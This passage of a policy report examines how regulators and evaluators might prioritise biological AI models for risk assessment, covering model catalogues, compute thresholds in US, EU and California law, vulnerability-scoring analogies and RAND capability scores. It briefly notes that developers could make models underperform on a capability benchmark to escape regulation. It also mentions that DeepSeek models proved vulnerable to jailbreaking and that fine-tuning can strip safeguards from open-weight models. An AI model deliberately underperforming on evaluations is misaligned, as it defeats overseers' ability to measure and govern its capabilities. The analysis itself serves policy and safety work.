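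This shared ancestry could save evaluators a lot of work, because four detailed assessments could inform the risk ratings of all 87 models in the four families. For example, if tests showed that ESM-2 was unexpectedly good at predicting which mutations help a virus, an evaluator could move all 58 of its descendants up the queue. But the saving is limited, because 943 models in the database have no recorded parent.

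A bad result for the base model is a good reason to look at its descendants, but a good result does little to justify skipping them, because fine-tuning is meant to add abilities that the base model lacks. At least 38 models in the database used training data from GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and a descendant trained on such data may be able to do things that its base model can't. Epoch AI and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* both warn that fine-tuning can also undo the effects of filtering an open model's training data.

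The inference can also overstate a model's risk. Developers often fine-tune models to predict what a protein does or to classify sequences by organism. A descendant that only sorts enzymes into groups may be much less worrying than a base model that developers can adapt to many tasks, so giving both the same rating could put a harmless tool in the queue for detailed assessment.

Evaluators could learn more from the base model, ESM-2, by fine-tuning it on several kinds of data, including safe stand-ins for dangerous sequences, and measuring what each version could do. They could then compare a new descendant with the version most like it. Even if this cost ten times as much as assessing a single descendant, it would cost less than a fifth as much as assessing all 58. But a mistake about ESM-2 would affect every rating based on it, and 58 matching ratings could look like strong evidence when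 they all depended on one test.

The family tree could also help with reassessment. The database links each fine-tuned model to its parent, and each research agent to the models it calls on. A new finding about a base model could therefore trigger reassessment of everything connected to it. But the tree covers only relationships that papers disclose, so it omits versions of ESM-2 that people fine-tune privately. It will also go out of date as developers adopt newer base models, such as ESMC, an openly available protein model from Biohub.

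### Why the editions don't show a trend

Villalobos and Atanasov announced the 2025 edition, which covered over 360 models. The two editions used different criteria for including models, so their totals don't show that the field more than tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* explains that the earlier collection came mainly from a literature review and was meant to cover the most historically relevant models, along with significant ones from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 edition covers models from September 2024 onward and is meant to include obscure ones too.

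Comparing the safeguard figures in the 2025 and 2026 editions doesn't show what developers changed. Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models in the 2025 edition. The 2026 figure is 3.2%, or 1.4% without the frontier language models added that year, so the share appears to rise slightly or fall sharply depending on whether those models are included. The 2025 edition was also weighted towards prominent models, which tend to have more safeguards, and it counted risk evaluations as a safeguard, while the 2026 edition reports them separately.

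The share of fine-tuned models presents the same difficulty. In June 2025, 60 of the 368 records (16%) listed a base model, compared with 21% in 2026. Developers may be fine-tuning more, or the newer extraction process may be better at recording it. To measure a trend, the team would have to run the 2026 process on papers from earlier years.

A third count comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026) analysed 480 models. Of these, 383 came from Epoch AI's older dataset as it stood in January 2026, so this is not an independent count of the field. The researchers took the other 97 from five review articles that they chose for scientific impact and relevance.

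The review articles listed 130 models, of which only 33 were already in the older dataset. That dataset aimed to cover the most important models but lacked about three-quarters of those that prominent reviews discussed. Some of the gap may come from differences in scope.

This overlap also allows a capture-recapture estimate, the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations. If the older dataset contained the same share of all models as it did of the reviewed ones (33 of 130, or 25%), its 383 models would imply a total of about 1,500. The true total is probably much higher, because both sources favour well-known models and so overlap more than two random samples would. The 2026 edition, which had a broader scope, found nearly 1,200 models from about 17 months alone.

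### What the catalogue leaves out

Manlangit and colleagues found that the database was missing influential tools, including ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins. ProteinMPNN was probably missing because it came out in 2022, before the period the database covers. ESM-2 and ESM-3 were listed in the general-purpose category, so a search for protein engineering did not return them.

The extraction instructions seem to have caused the second problem. Under them, a model focused on a single domain, such as proteins, belongs in the category for that domain, but they also give ESM as an example of a general-purpose model. An evaluator who searched only by main category could miss the ESM family, from which 58 other models descend. For triage, it would be safer to search the field that lists every category a model could fit.

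The problem is worse in catalogues that cover all of AI. Manlangit and colleagues found three newer versions of RFdiffusion, a protein design tool, in the protein engineering data, but only the original in the general database they used for comparison. A regulator who relied on a general register might assess the original and miss its successors.

Some models are not described in any paper. Epoch AI says it has limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. An expert whom NTI interviewed described a growing number of companies that sell biological design through websites and programming interfaces. A search of academic papers will miss the models behind these services if the companies don't publish papers about them.

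Even a complete catalogue would not show which models are dangerous. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, points out that a catalogue can record a model's existence, size, openness and reported safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do. For example, Aharony reports that researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the 285 designs worked. A reader could not learn this from the model's documented size (40 billion parameters) or its filtered training data.

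The size of a biological model is an especially poor substitute for testing it. Aharony notes that larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones, and Epoch AI gives less weight to training compute for biological models than for language models.

Some of the catalogue's other fields may also be useful, but experiments are needed to find out. One of Aharony's open questions is how well a model trained without viral sequences can handle viruses, using what it has learned from other forms of life. If such models do badly, the training data field helps show which tools need assessment. If they do well, removing viral data achieves little, and an evaluator should not give a model lower priority because of it.

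Aharony is unsure how large this research gap is, and concedes that general-purpose models may make specialised ones irrelevant and that laboratory skill may matter more than design. Evaluators could at least test the proxies by giving the same tasks to 30 famous and 30 obscure tools from the same category and checking whether fame, openness or training data predicted the results.

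## Training-compute thresholds in law

Several laws select AI models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, laws most often use this measure to define a frontier model. Training compute is closely related to model size, which is a poor guide to what a biological model can do.

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, when they can still change any decision about the model. They can do this because they have to book chips and electricity months before a large training run. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test.

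### Estimating training compute

A standard approximation for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of data that the model reads, such as parts of words or letters of DNA. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

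An outsider who knows the hardware can estimate a model's training compute without seeing the model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, carry out about 3 × 10^25 operations. The arithmetic takes minutes, but the leading companies often keep parameter counts and hardware details secret, so a regulator may have to ask them.

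### Three laws and four thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), set one threshold for models in general and a much lower one for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The EU and California laws are in force. The EU threshold is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of that article of the AI Act, and California's is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53.

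| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Models covered | Any model | General-purpose models | Foundation models, meaning broadly trained and adaptable ones |
| Consequence of crossing it | Reports to the government, including red-teaming results | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, evaluate and secure the model | Public transparency report, with more duties for large developers |
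| Who can change it | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Changed? | No, revoked in January 2025 | Not in the text of July 2026 | No |

The US and the EU set different thresholds partly because they had different aims. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the US order targeted only models above the frontier of the time, while the EU also wanted to cover the most advanced existing models. When the European Commission published *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it.

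Of the three, only the EU law directly requires developers to evaluate every model it classes as posing systemic risk. The US order called for companies to report the results of red-teaming, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. Under SB 53, any developer that crosses the compute threshold must publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. Only those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with a very capable model could therefore comply without publishing a risk assessment.

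California's basic transparency report doesn't have to include the training compute either, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has broken the law or stayed below the threshold.

After California, New York and Illinois became the second and third states with laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Evo 2 and the biological threshold

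The Arc Institute's genome model Evo 2 shows how far apart the thresholds are. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

This is 22 times the old US threshold for biological models, but less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of California's. The formula gives only a rough estimate for Evo 2, because its architecture differs from that of most language models, but even an error of a factor of four would not move it across any of the thresholds.

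The smaller version of Evo 2 is much closer to the old biological threshold. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.01 × 10^23 operations, 1% above the threshold. The formula is far too rough to show whether the order would have covered the model. Arc released both versions in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so nobody had to decide. The order also placed its reporting duty on "companies", so it is unclear how it would have treated a non-profit such as Arc, or the university laboratories that build many biological AI tools.

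Epoch AI reports that training compute for biological tools ranges from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^23 covers only tools near the top of the range. One of them, the protein model xTrimoPGLM, already existed when Biden signed the order. Its 100 billion parameters and trillion training tokens imply about 6 × 10^23 operations.

Many influential tools are far below the threshold. ProteinMPNN, for example, has about 1.7 million parameters. The formula is only a rough fit for this model, but it implies that a model of that size would need about 10^16 training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, roughly a thousand times as many as Evo 2 used.

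Lowering the threshold would catch more biological models but would do little to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Epoch AI thinks data limits these models more than compute does. If a laboratory measures how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies, a small model trained on those measurements may predict escape better than a large model trained without them, and the training could take very little extra compute. By contrast, Evo 2 was trained with a great deal of compute but on filtered data.

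The order took the type of data into account, since its lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. But this condition left out tools that learn mainly from protein structures or chemical measurements, and it treated the genomes of harmless bacteria the same as those of pandemic viruses. A rule for biological AI tools would probably work better if it started with the data and used compute as a secondary criterion.

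A biological compute threshold may still be useful, because the tools above it are mostly large foundation models, which are hard to rate from documents. An evaluator could read the papers for small tools and test every model above 10^23 operations hands-on.

### A first filter for general-purpose models

Compute is a better proxy for general-purpose models, because more training compute has generally made them better at many tasks. A language model can become good at virology without anyone intending it, so the danger won't be apparent from its developer's stated purpose. Regulators can apply a compute threshold without guessing which dangerous skill will appear, and can use it to set aside thousands of small models with almost no effort.

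A compute threshold can also identify a model before it is trained, so a company that expects to cross the threshold can plan tests and safeguards in advance. SB 53, for example, counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

The filter will become less selective as training runs grow. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the following totals for the end of 2028:

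| Threshold | Models above it (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 103–306 |
| 10^26 (California and the old US order) | 45–148 |

The forecast starts from the compute likely to be available for AI and divides the share used for training among models of different sizes, following trends from 2017 to 2023. The median forecasts are probably too low, because the database used for those trends includes only notable models. The number of models above each threshold rises faster every year.

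These are too many models to put each one through the most expensive tests. METR reports a cost of $1.9 million for a laboratory uplift trial. At that price, running one trial for every model above the EU threshold would cost about $200 million to $580 million. By 2028, regulators who rely on the EU threshold will probably need a second stage of triage for the models above it.

A relative threshold would keep the workload steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer's duties could then depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which might be secret.

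### Capability without more training compute

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that models below California's threshold can still pose risks, and gives DeepSeek's models as an example. In tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that their safeguards were weak, but doesn't show that they had more dangerous knowledge. Still, weak safeguards matter more in a capable model, and DeepSeek built capable models with relatively little compute.

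DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion used for each token count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold and 3% of California's.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 2 × 10^25 in December 2026. Epoch AI has estimated a doubling time of about eight months for language models, which would bring the figure below 4 × 10^24 and put the model below the EU threshold as well.

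Improvements made after the main training run are harder still to capture. SB 53 captures some of them by counting the compute that a developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If the main run took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the model over the 10^26 threshold. A search engine, laboratory software or more time to work on each answer could also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack, but none of these adds to its training compute.

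SB 53 also covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A small company that downloads a very large open-weight model and makes it dangerous by removing its safeguards with a little fine-tuning would have no duties under this part of the law, though the original developer might.

Any sharp threshold also gives developers an incentive to stay just below it. Critics cited in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* call this a regulatory cliff. A developer that expects to use 1.02 × 10^26 operations could cut 3% from the training run and avoid all the duties with a model that is nearly as capable.

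### Using compute with other criteria

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only used to decide which models get scrutiny, so it doesn't have to measure danger accurately. This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and tests, and the tests can then clear the model. In the EU, developers may be able to avoid these requirements. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that they can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about a model's capabilities.

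The reply is much weaker for missed models, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes scrutiny unless the law has another way to reach it. Under the EU law, the Commission can act on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of scientists, to designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and its benchmark results. This power could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's, but probably not a specialised biological AI tool, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

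SB 53 gives no official a similar power. It adds a revenue criterion, but this reduces the number of developers with heavy duties and can't bring in a model that the compute threshold missed. Revenue measures how easily a company can bear the cost of regulation, and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. The legislature acknowledged the gap in the law itself, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need additional legislation.

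*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned and which informed SB 53, favours combining compute with other metrics for most purposes. The obvious metric to add is a capability score. For instance, a law could cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model trained with more than 10^24 that passes a set score on a cheap virology benchmark. The second condition would catch efficient models, but someone would have to replace the benchmark once models saturated it, and developers would have a reason to make their models underperform.

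### Who can change a threshold

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to replace its provisional thresholds with a full technical definition and to update that definition regularly, so a single official could have changed the thresholds quickly. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but had not finalised it when a new president quickly ended the whole scheme by revoking the order.

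In the EU, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It does this by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could move away from compute without a new law. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25.

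California's procedure is slower. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass an amendment to change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. Removing it keeps the decision with elected representatives, but a threshold could be out of date for a year or more before they act.

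The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible tests for a law, but they favour compute over capability scores because nobody can know a model's scores before training it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main design decisions still facing California.

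Larger legal changes may supersede the annual review. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. If those standards applied to every developer, the compute threshold would matter much less. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would instead override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

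Regulators will want to raise a threshold as more models cross it, to keep their workload manageable, but they will also have reason to lower it as algorithms improve, because the same dangerous capability will take less compute. The EU and California procedures both make an increase more likely, since they are meant to keep the definition focused on the most advanced models. However, raising the threshold could exclude a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, which is no less dangerous because a competitor has released a stronger one.

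Before raising a threshold, a regulator could test a sample of the models that the change would exempt from regulation. To assess a move from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it might run cheap benchmarks on 20 models trained with compute between those figures, then have experts red-team any that scored well. Finding several dangerous models would be a strong reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

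## Software vulnerabilities: triage checked against outcomes

Testing a sample of exempt models shows what they can do, but not whether anyone will misuse them. Software security is one of the few fields where researchers have compared triage rules with what attackers did next.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code, and finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, which would be about 1,400 of those counted so far in 2026.

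Companies can't fix every software flaw. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month. A company that picked those flaws at random would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that no attacker uses.

### Three ways to rank a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit, what access an attacker needs first, and how much damage an attack could do. Most organisations use the base score, which doesn't change when new evidence about attacks comes in.

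The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security teams, publishes new scores daily. A machine-learning model calculates them from information such as the flaw's age, the software's maker, online mentions and any published code for exploiting it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do.

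The third method uses a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains mainly to tell federal agencies what to fix.

Severity and likelihood of exploitation often rank flaws differently. The SANS Internet Storm Center gives the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks, which is less dangerous in practice than a flaw with a score of 6.5 that criminals are using in ransomware campaigns. But likelihood also has to be weighed together with the loss an attack would cause. Suppose a company is sure to be among the targets if attackers exploit either of two flaws. The first has a 50% chance of exploitation this month and would cost the company $20,000, so the expected loss is $10,000. The second has a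 1% chance and would cost $2 million, so the expected loss is $20,000, and the company should fix it first.

This calculation works only if the probabilities are accurate. Jacobs and colleagues report that version 3 of EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call very low. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect. Low scores are easy to get when the event is rare. Attackers exploited about 4% of flaws in the test month, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04, which is still much worse than EPSS.

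### A severity rule against a prediction

Security researchers judge a triage rule by its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. In medical screening, these measures are called sensitivity and positive predictive value.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares a common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more to an EPSS rule with roughly the same coverage. According to *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage*, the company, which develops EPSS, took the scores of 1 February 2025 and waited 30 days to see which flaws attackers exploited. The post doesn't give the EPSS cut-off. The figures below apply the published percentages to 10,000 flaws.

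| | CVSS 7 or more | EPSS version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws selected | 5,070 (50.7%) | 600 (6%) |
| Efficiency | 6% | 47% |
| Selected and exploited | about 300 | about 280 |
| Selected but not exploited | about 4,770 | about 320 |

The CVSS rule covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws, which implies that attackers exploited about 400 of the 10,000. The difference between 300 and 280 may be due to rounding. Picking half of all flaws at random would have covered about half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule did only about 1.5 times as well as chance. The EPSS rule did about 12 times as well as chance.

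An earlier test gave a similar result. Jacobs and colleagues scored flaws with EPSS version 3 on 1 December 2022 and recorded exploitation until 30 December. A CVSS cut-off of 7 selected 58.1% of all flaws, while an EPSS cut-off of 0.088 selected 7.3%. Each cut-off covered about 82% of the exploited flaws.

Comparing rules at the same workload is more useful for an organisation with a fixed capacity. AI evaluators are in much the same position because they have a limited number of expert teams. When each rule could select about 15% of flaws, close to what the median company fixes in a month, CVSS covered 33.5% of the exploited flaws and EPSS version 3 covered 90.4%.

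The KEV list had poor coverage in the same test. It selected only 0.5% of flaws, and the listed flaws that attackers exploited during the month made up just 5.9% of all exploited flaws. The list records past attacks, so it can't include a flaw until somebody has exploited it and somebody else has noticed. Listed flaws also don't all stay in use, and attackers exploited 53.2% of them during the month.

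EPSS's own developers ran all these tests. Anyone can download the scores for a past date, but FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, so outsiders have to find their own record of attacks. *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"* (Heaton, 2026) used the KEV list. Of 400,837 flaws, an EPSS cut-off of 0.1 selected 17,217 and covered 73.7% of those on the list, while a CVSS cut-off of 9 selected 54,012 and covered 36.1%. This agrees in direction with the developers' results, but Heaton seems to have used recent scores for flaws that attackers exploited years ago. A flaw's EPSS score tends to rise after evidence of attacks appears, so the comparison is biased towards EPSS.

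### What counts as exploited

In Heaton's test, the EPSS rule had an efficiency of 7.4%, compared with 47% in the developers' test. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of exploitation. EPSS counts any attempt, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Its data sources record attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month, whereas the KEV list had 1,733 entries in total.

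Both records miss some attacks. Jacobs and colleagues note that most of their sensors detect only attacks that someone has written a signature for, and that the sensors detect attacks over the internet better than attacks on cars or medical devices. KEV can miss even widespread attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reported in December 2026 that VulnCheck's decoy systems had recorded attacks on eight flaws in a medical records program, and none of those flaws was in the KEV list.

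The choice of record also affects estimates of how much the danger has grown in 2026. If the exploited share has stayed at 1.4% while the number of flaws has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled. KEV additions rose by only 37% while published flaws rose by 105%, according to Cisco Talos research described in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled* (Hinton, 2026). Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig, 2026, in The Record).

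The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones. One reason is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without making anyone less safe. The 1.4% figure is therefore rough, but by any of these counts attackers exploit only a small fraction of flaws.

### The National Vulnerability Database's backlog

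Triage also depends on information that somebody has to produce. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose analysts add severity scores, lists of affected products and other details to CVE records. NIST used to aim to do this for every record. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NIST publicly acknowledged the backlog in early 2024.

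For the next two years NIST kept trying to analyse everything. It completed roughly 42,000 records in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*. That is far more than the 25,068 flaws published in 2022, but the backlog still grew.

In April 2026 NIST gave up the goal and chose three groups of records to analyse in full:

- flaws in the KEV list, which it aims to analyse within a day
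- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in software that a 2021 executive order treats as critical

Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't analyse them automatically. It also stopped routinely analysing the backlog from before March 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports.

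These criteria use evidence of past attacks and the importance of the software, but no forecast of future attacks. A flaw in ordinary commercial software may therefore wait for analysis until attackers have used it. NIST could have added flaws with high EPSS scores as a fourth group, though its analysts would have had more work.

The cutback could also make forecasts worse. EPSS version 3 took severity details, weakness types and vendor names from the database, and version 4 added the original CVE records as a backup source. AI evaluators could face the same problem if they relied on a catalogue such as Epoch AI's and its staff stopped filling in some fields.

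NIST analysts also no longer automatically reanalyze a record after someone modifies it, according to *NIST Just Changed How It Tracks and Prioritizes CVEs* (Jha, 2026). This saves time on trivial edits, but an important change may go unexamined. The equivalent for an AI model would be leaving its risk rating unchanged after its developer had published the weights.

CISA went further towards combining severity with likelihood in a June directive (CISA 2026), which tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. According to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, it shortens the deadline for fixes to as little as three days and uses four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV list, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control they would gain. The last criterion measures severity, and the other three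 mostly concern likelihood. Agencies can apply all four without estimating a probability.

### What AI evaluators can borrow

A capability score for an AI model is like a CVSS score, because it describes what could happen if someone misused the model. The Global Risk Index's separate score for maturity and availability is relevant to likelihood. But neither score is a probability, so an evaluator can't multiply them to get an expected loss.

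EPSS also shows how much effort a frequently revised score can save. The first version used 16 facts available when a flaw was published. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that this version matched the coverage of a CVSS 7 rule with 61% less work. Later versions, which recalculate scores every day, cut the work by nearly 90%. Daily revision doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the later versions also used a more complex model and far more data, and the test periods differed.

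EPSS can update its scores daily because software collects most of the inputs. A similar program could watch for signs that a biological AI tool had become easier to misuse, such as the release of its weights, a version trained on viral data, or a package that lets an AI agent run it. Any of these could move the tool up the queue for detailed assessment. The program would probably save less work than EPSS does, because EPSS's developers can learn from past attacks how much weight to give each sign, while AI evaluators would have to guess.

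Even a good predictor needs updating. Empirical Security says that the accuracy of EPSS version 3 slipped slightly over two years. When version 4 replaced it, the same cut-off selected a different share of flaws, so organisations that kept their old cut-off unintentionally changed their workload. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 in June 2026 and reported that it ranked flaws 23% better than version 4 on the same data, by the company's own measure. An AI evaluator who adopts a new scoring method should likewise check how many models the old threshold would select for assessment before keeping it.

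The 30-day window is harder to apply to AI models. It suits companies that fix flaws in monthly rounds, because they can reconsider a skipped flaw the next month. But a flaw whose 30-day probability of exploitation stayed at 1% would have an 11.5% chance of being exploited within a year. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so the relevant probability covers all the years in which people will be able to use the model.

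### Missing outcomes

The main obstacle to an EPSS for AI models is a lack of outcomes to learn from. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records, each showing that attackers had tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. The records covered 12,243 flaws over six and a half years, and the test month included almost 8,000 exploited flaws. With that many cases, the margin of error on a coverage of 82% is less than one percentage point.

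Catastrophic misuse of AI models is too rare for triage to be checked against outcomes in this way. At the 1.0% annual probability in GovAI's scenario, lone attackers would cause one epidemic a century on average, so it would take about a thousand years to collect ten cases. Even then, if a triage rule had flagged the model involved in eight of the ten, the true share of cases it would flag could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

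Misuse of an AI model is also harder to detect than an attack on a software flaw. Such an attack has to reach the target's system, where a sensor may record it and identify the flaw. Someone who designs a protein with an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record. If an attack followed, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker could have managed without it.

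Acting on a warning can also make it harder to tell whether the warning was right. EPSS counts failed attempts, so it can still record an attack on a flaw after most companies have fixed it. But if a developer withdraws an AI model after a high risk rating and nobody misuses the model, the rating may have been wrong, or the withdrawal may have prevented the misuse. If ratings were checked only against recorded harm, the warnings that prevented the most harm would look like false alarms.

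Evaluators can check triage against the results of detailed assessments, used as a substitute outcome. To measure coverage, they would also need to assess some of the models that triage rejected. This would show how well easily obtained information predicts capability, but evaluators would still have to judge the likelihood of misuse.

For some models, attempts at misuse may be a better substitute. EPSS learns from attempted attacks, most of which presumably do little damage. A company that runs a model on its own computers can count the dangerous requests it blocks and the accounts it bans, and compare those counts with its earlier risk ratings. Such records would miss attackers who disguised their requests, and they wouldn't exist for models that people download and run themselves.

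## RAND's capability scores and if-then thresholds

Too few cases of misuse have been recorded for evaluators to learn from them which changes in a model matter, so evaluators have to rely on judgement. They can make these judgements in advance by basing a tool's risk rating on what the tool would enable someone to do. Developers and regulators then know beforehand which advances would change the rating.

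### A list of capabilities

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by a group centred on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists capabilities to test for. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues start from the kinds of laboratory research that US policy already treats as risky and, for each kind, give examples of AI capabilities that could lead to the same result. More than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, had already promised to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but their statement didn't define those capabilities.

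Governments have often regulated dangerous biology with lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow because an organism is either listed or not. Pannu and colleagues recommend against using these lists to test AI models. Biologists can now combine parts of different organisms, so a model might help create something that no list includes, and evaluators who tested only for listed pathogens could feel safer than they should. The group would keep the lists for controlling who can obtain the listed organisms.

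Testing for every capability would take too much effort, so the group would start with those that could contribute to a pandemic or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. A toxin can harm many people, but it doesn't spread from person to person. Ordinary laboratory safety prioritizes differently, giving more attention to smaller, more frequent accidents.

When the paper appeared, researchers had fully achieved and validated only one of the example capabilities. Watching for the others can help evaluators decide when to reassess a tool. But each entry is a general description, and someone has to turn it into a test before anyone can say a tool has reached it. The test also has to suit the type of model. Evo 2 can't answer written questions, so its evaluators adapted ProteinGym, a benchmark of ordinary performance at protein design and prediction.

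### Scoring severity and skill

An AI tool may have a capability on the list but be of little help to non-experts. RAND published a scoring tool in February 2026 that accounts for this. Its users rate how severe a biological modification would be and how much skill it requires, then judge how far AI lowers that requirement.

When an AI tool improves, the skill needed to make a modification can change, but the severity stays the same because it depends on the modification itself. In an invented example, a modification has a severity of 4 out of 5. Skill runs from 1 (anyone who can follow written instructions) to 5 (a few leading laboratories), and 3 means a trained biologist from another specialty. The modification takes two steps, design and laboratory work. Someone working alone has to manage both, so the harder step determines the skill needed.

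| | Design | Laboratory work | Overall skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| First version of the tool | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Improved version | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first version suggests designs, but only a specialist can prepare its inputs and recognise a good result. The improved version does both for the user. Design becomes two levels easier, but the overall skill needed falls by only one level because laboratory work is now the harder step. Improving the design tool further wouldn't change the overall score, but a different AI model that made the laboratory work easier would lower it, even though the design tool hadn't changed.

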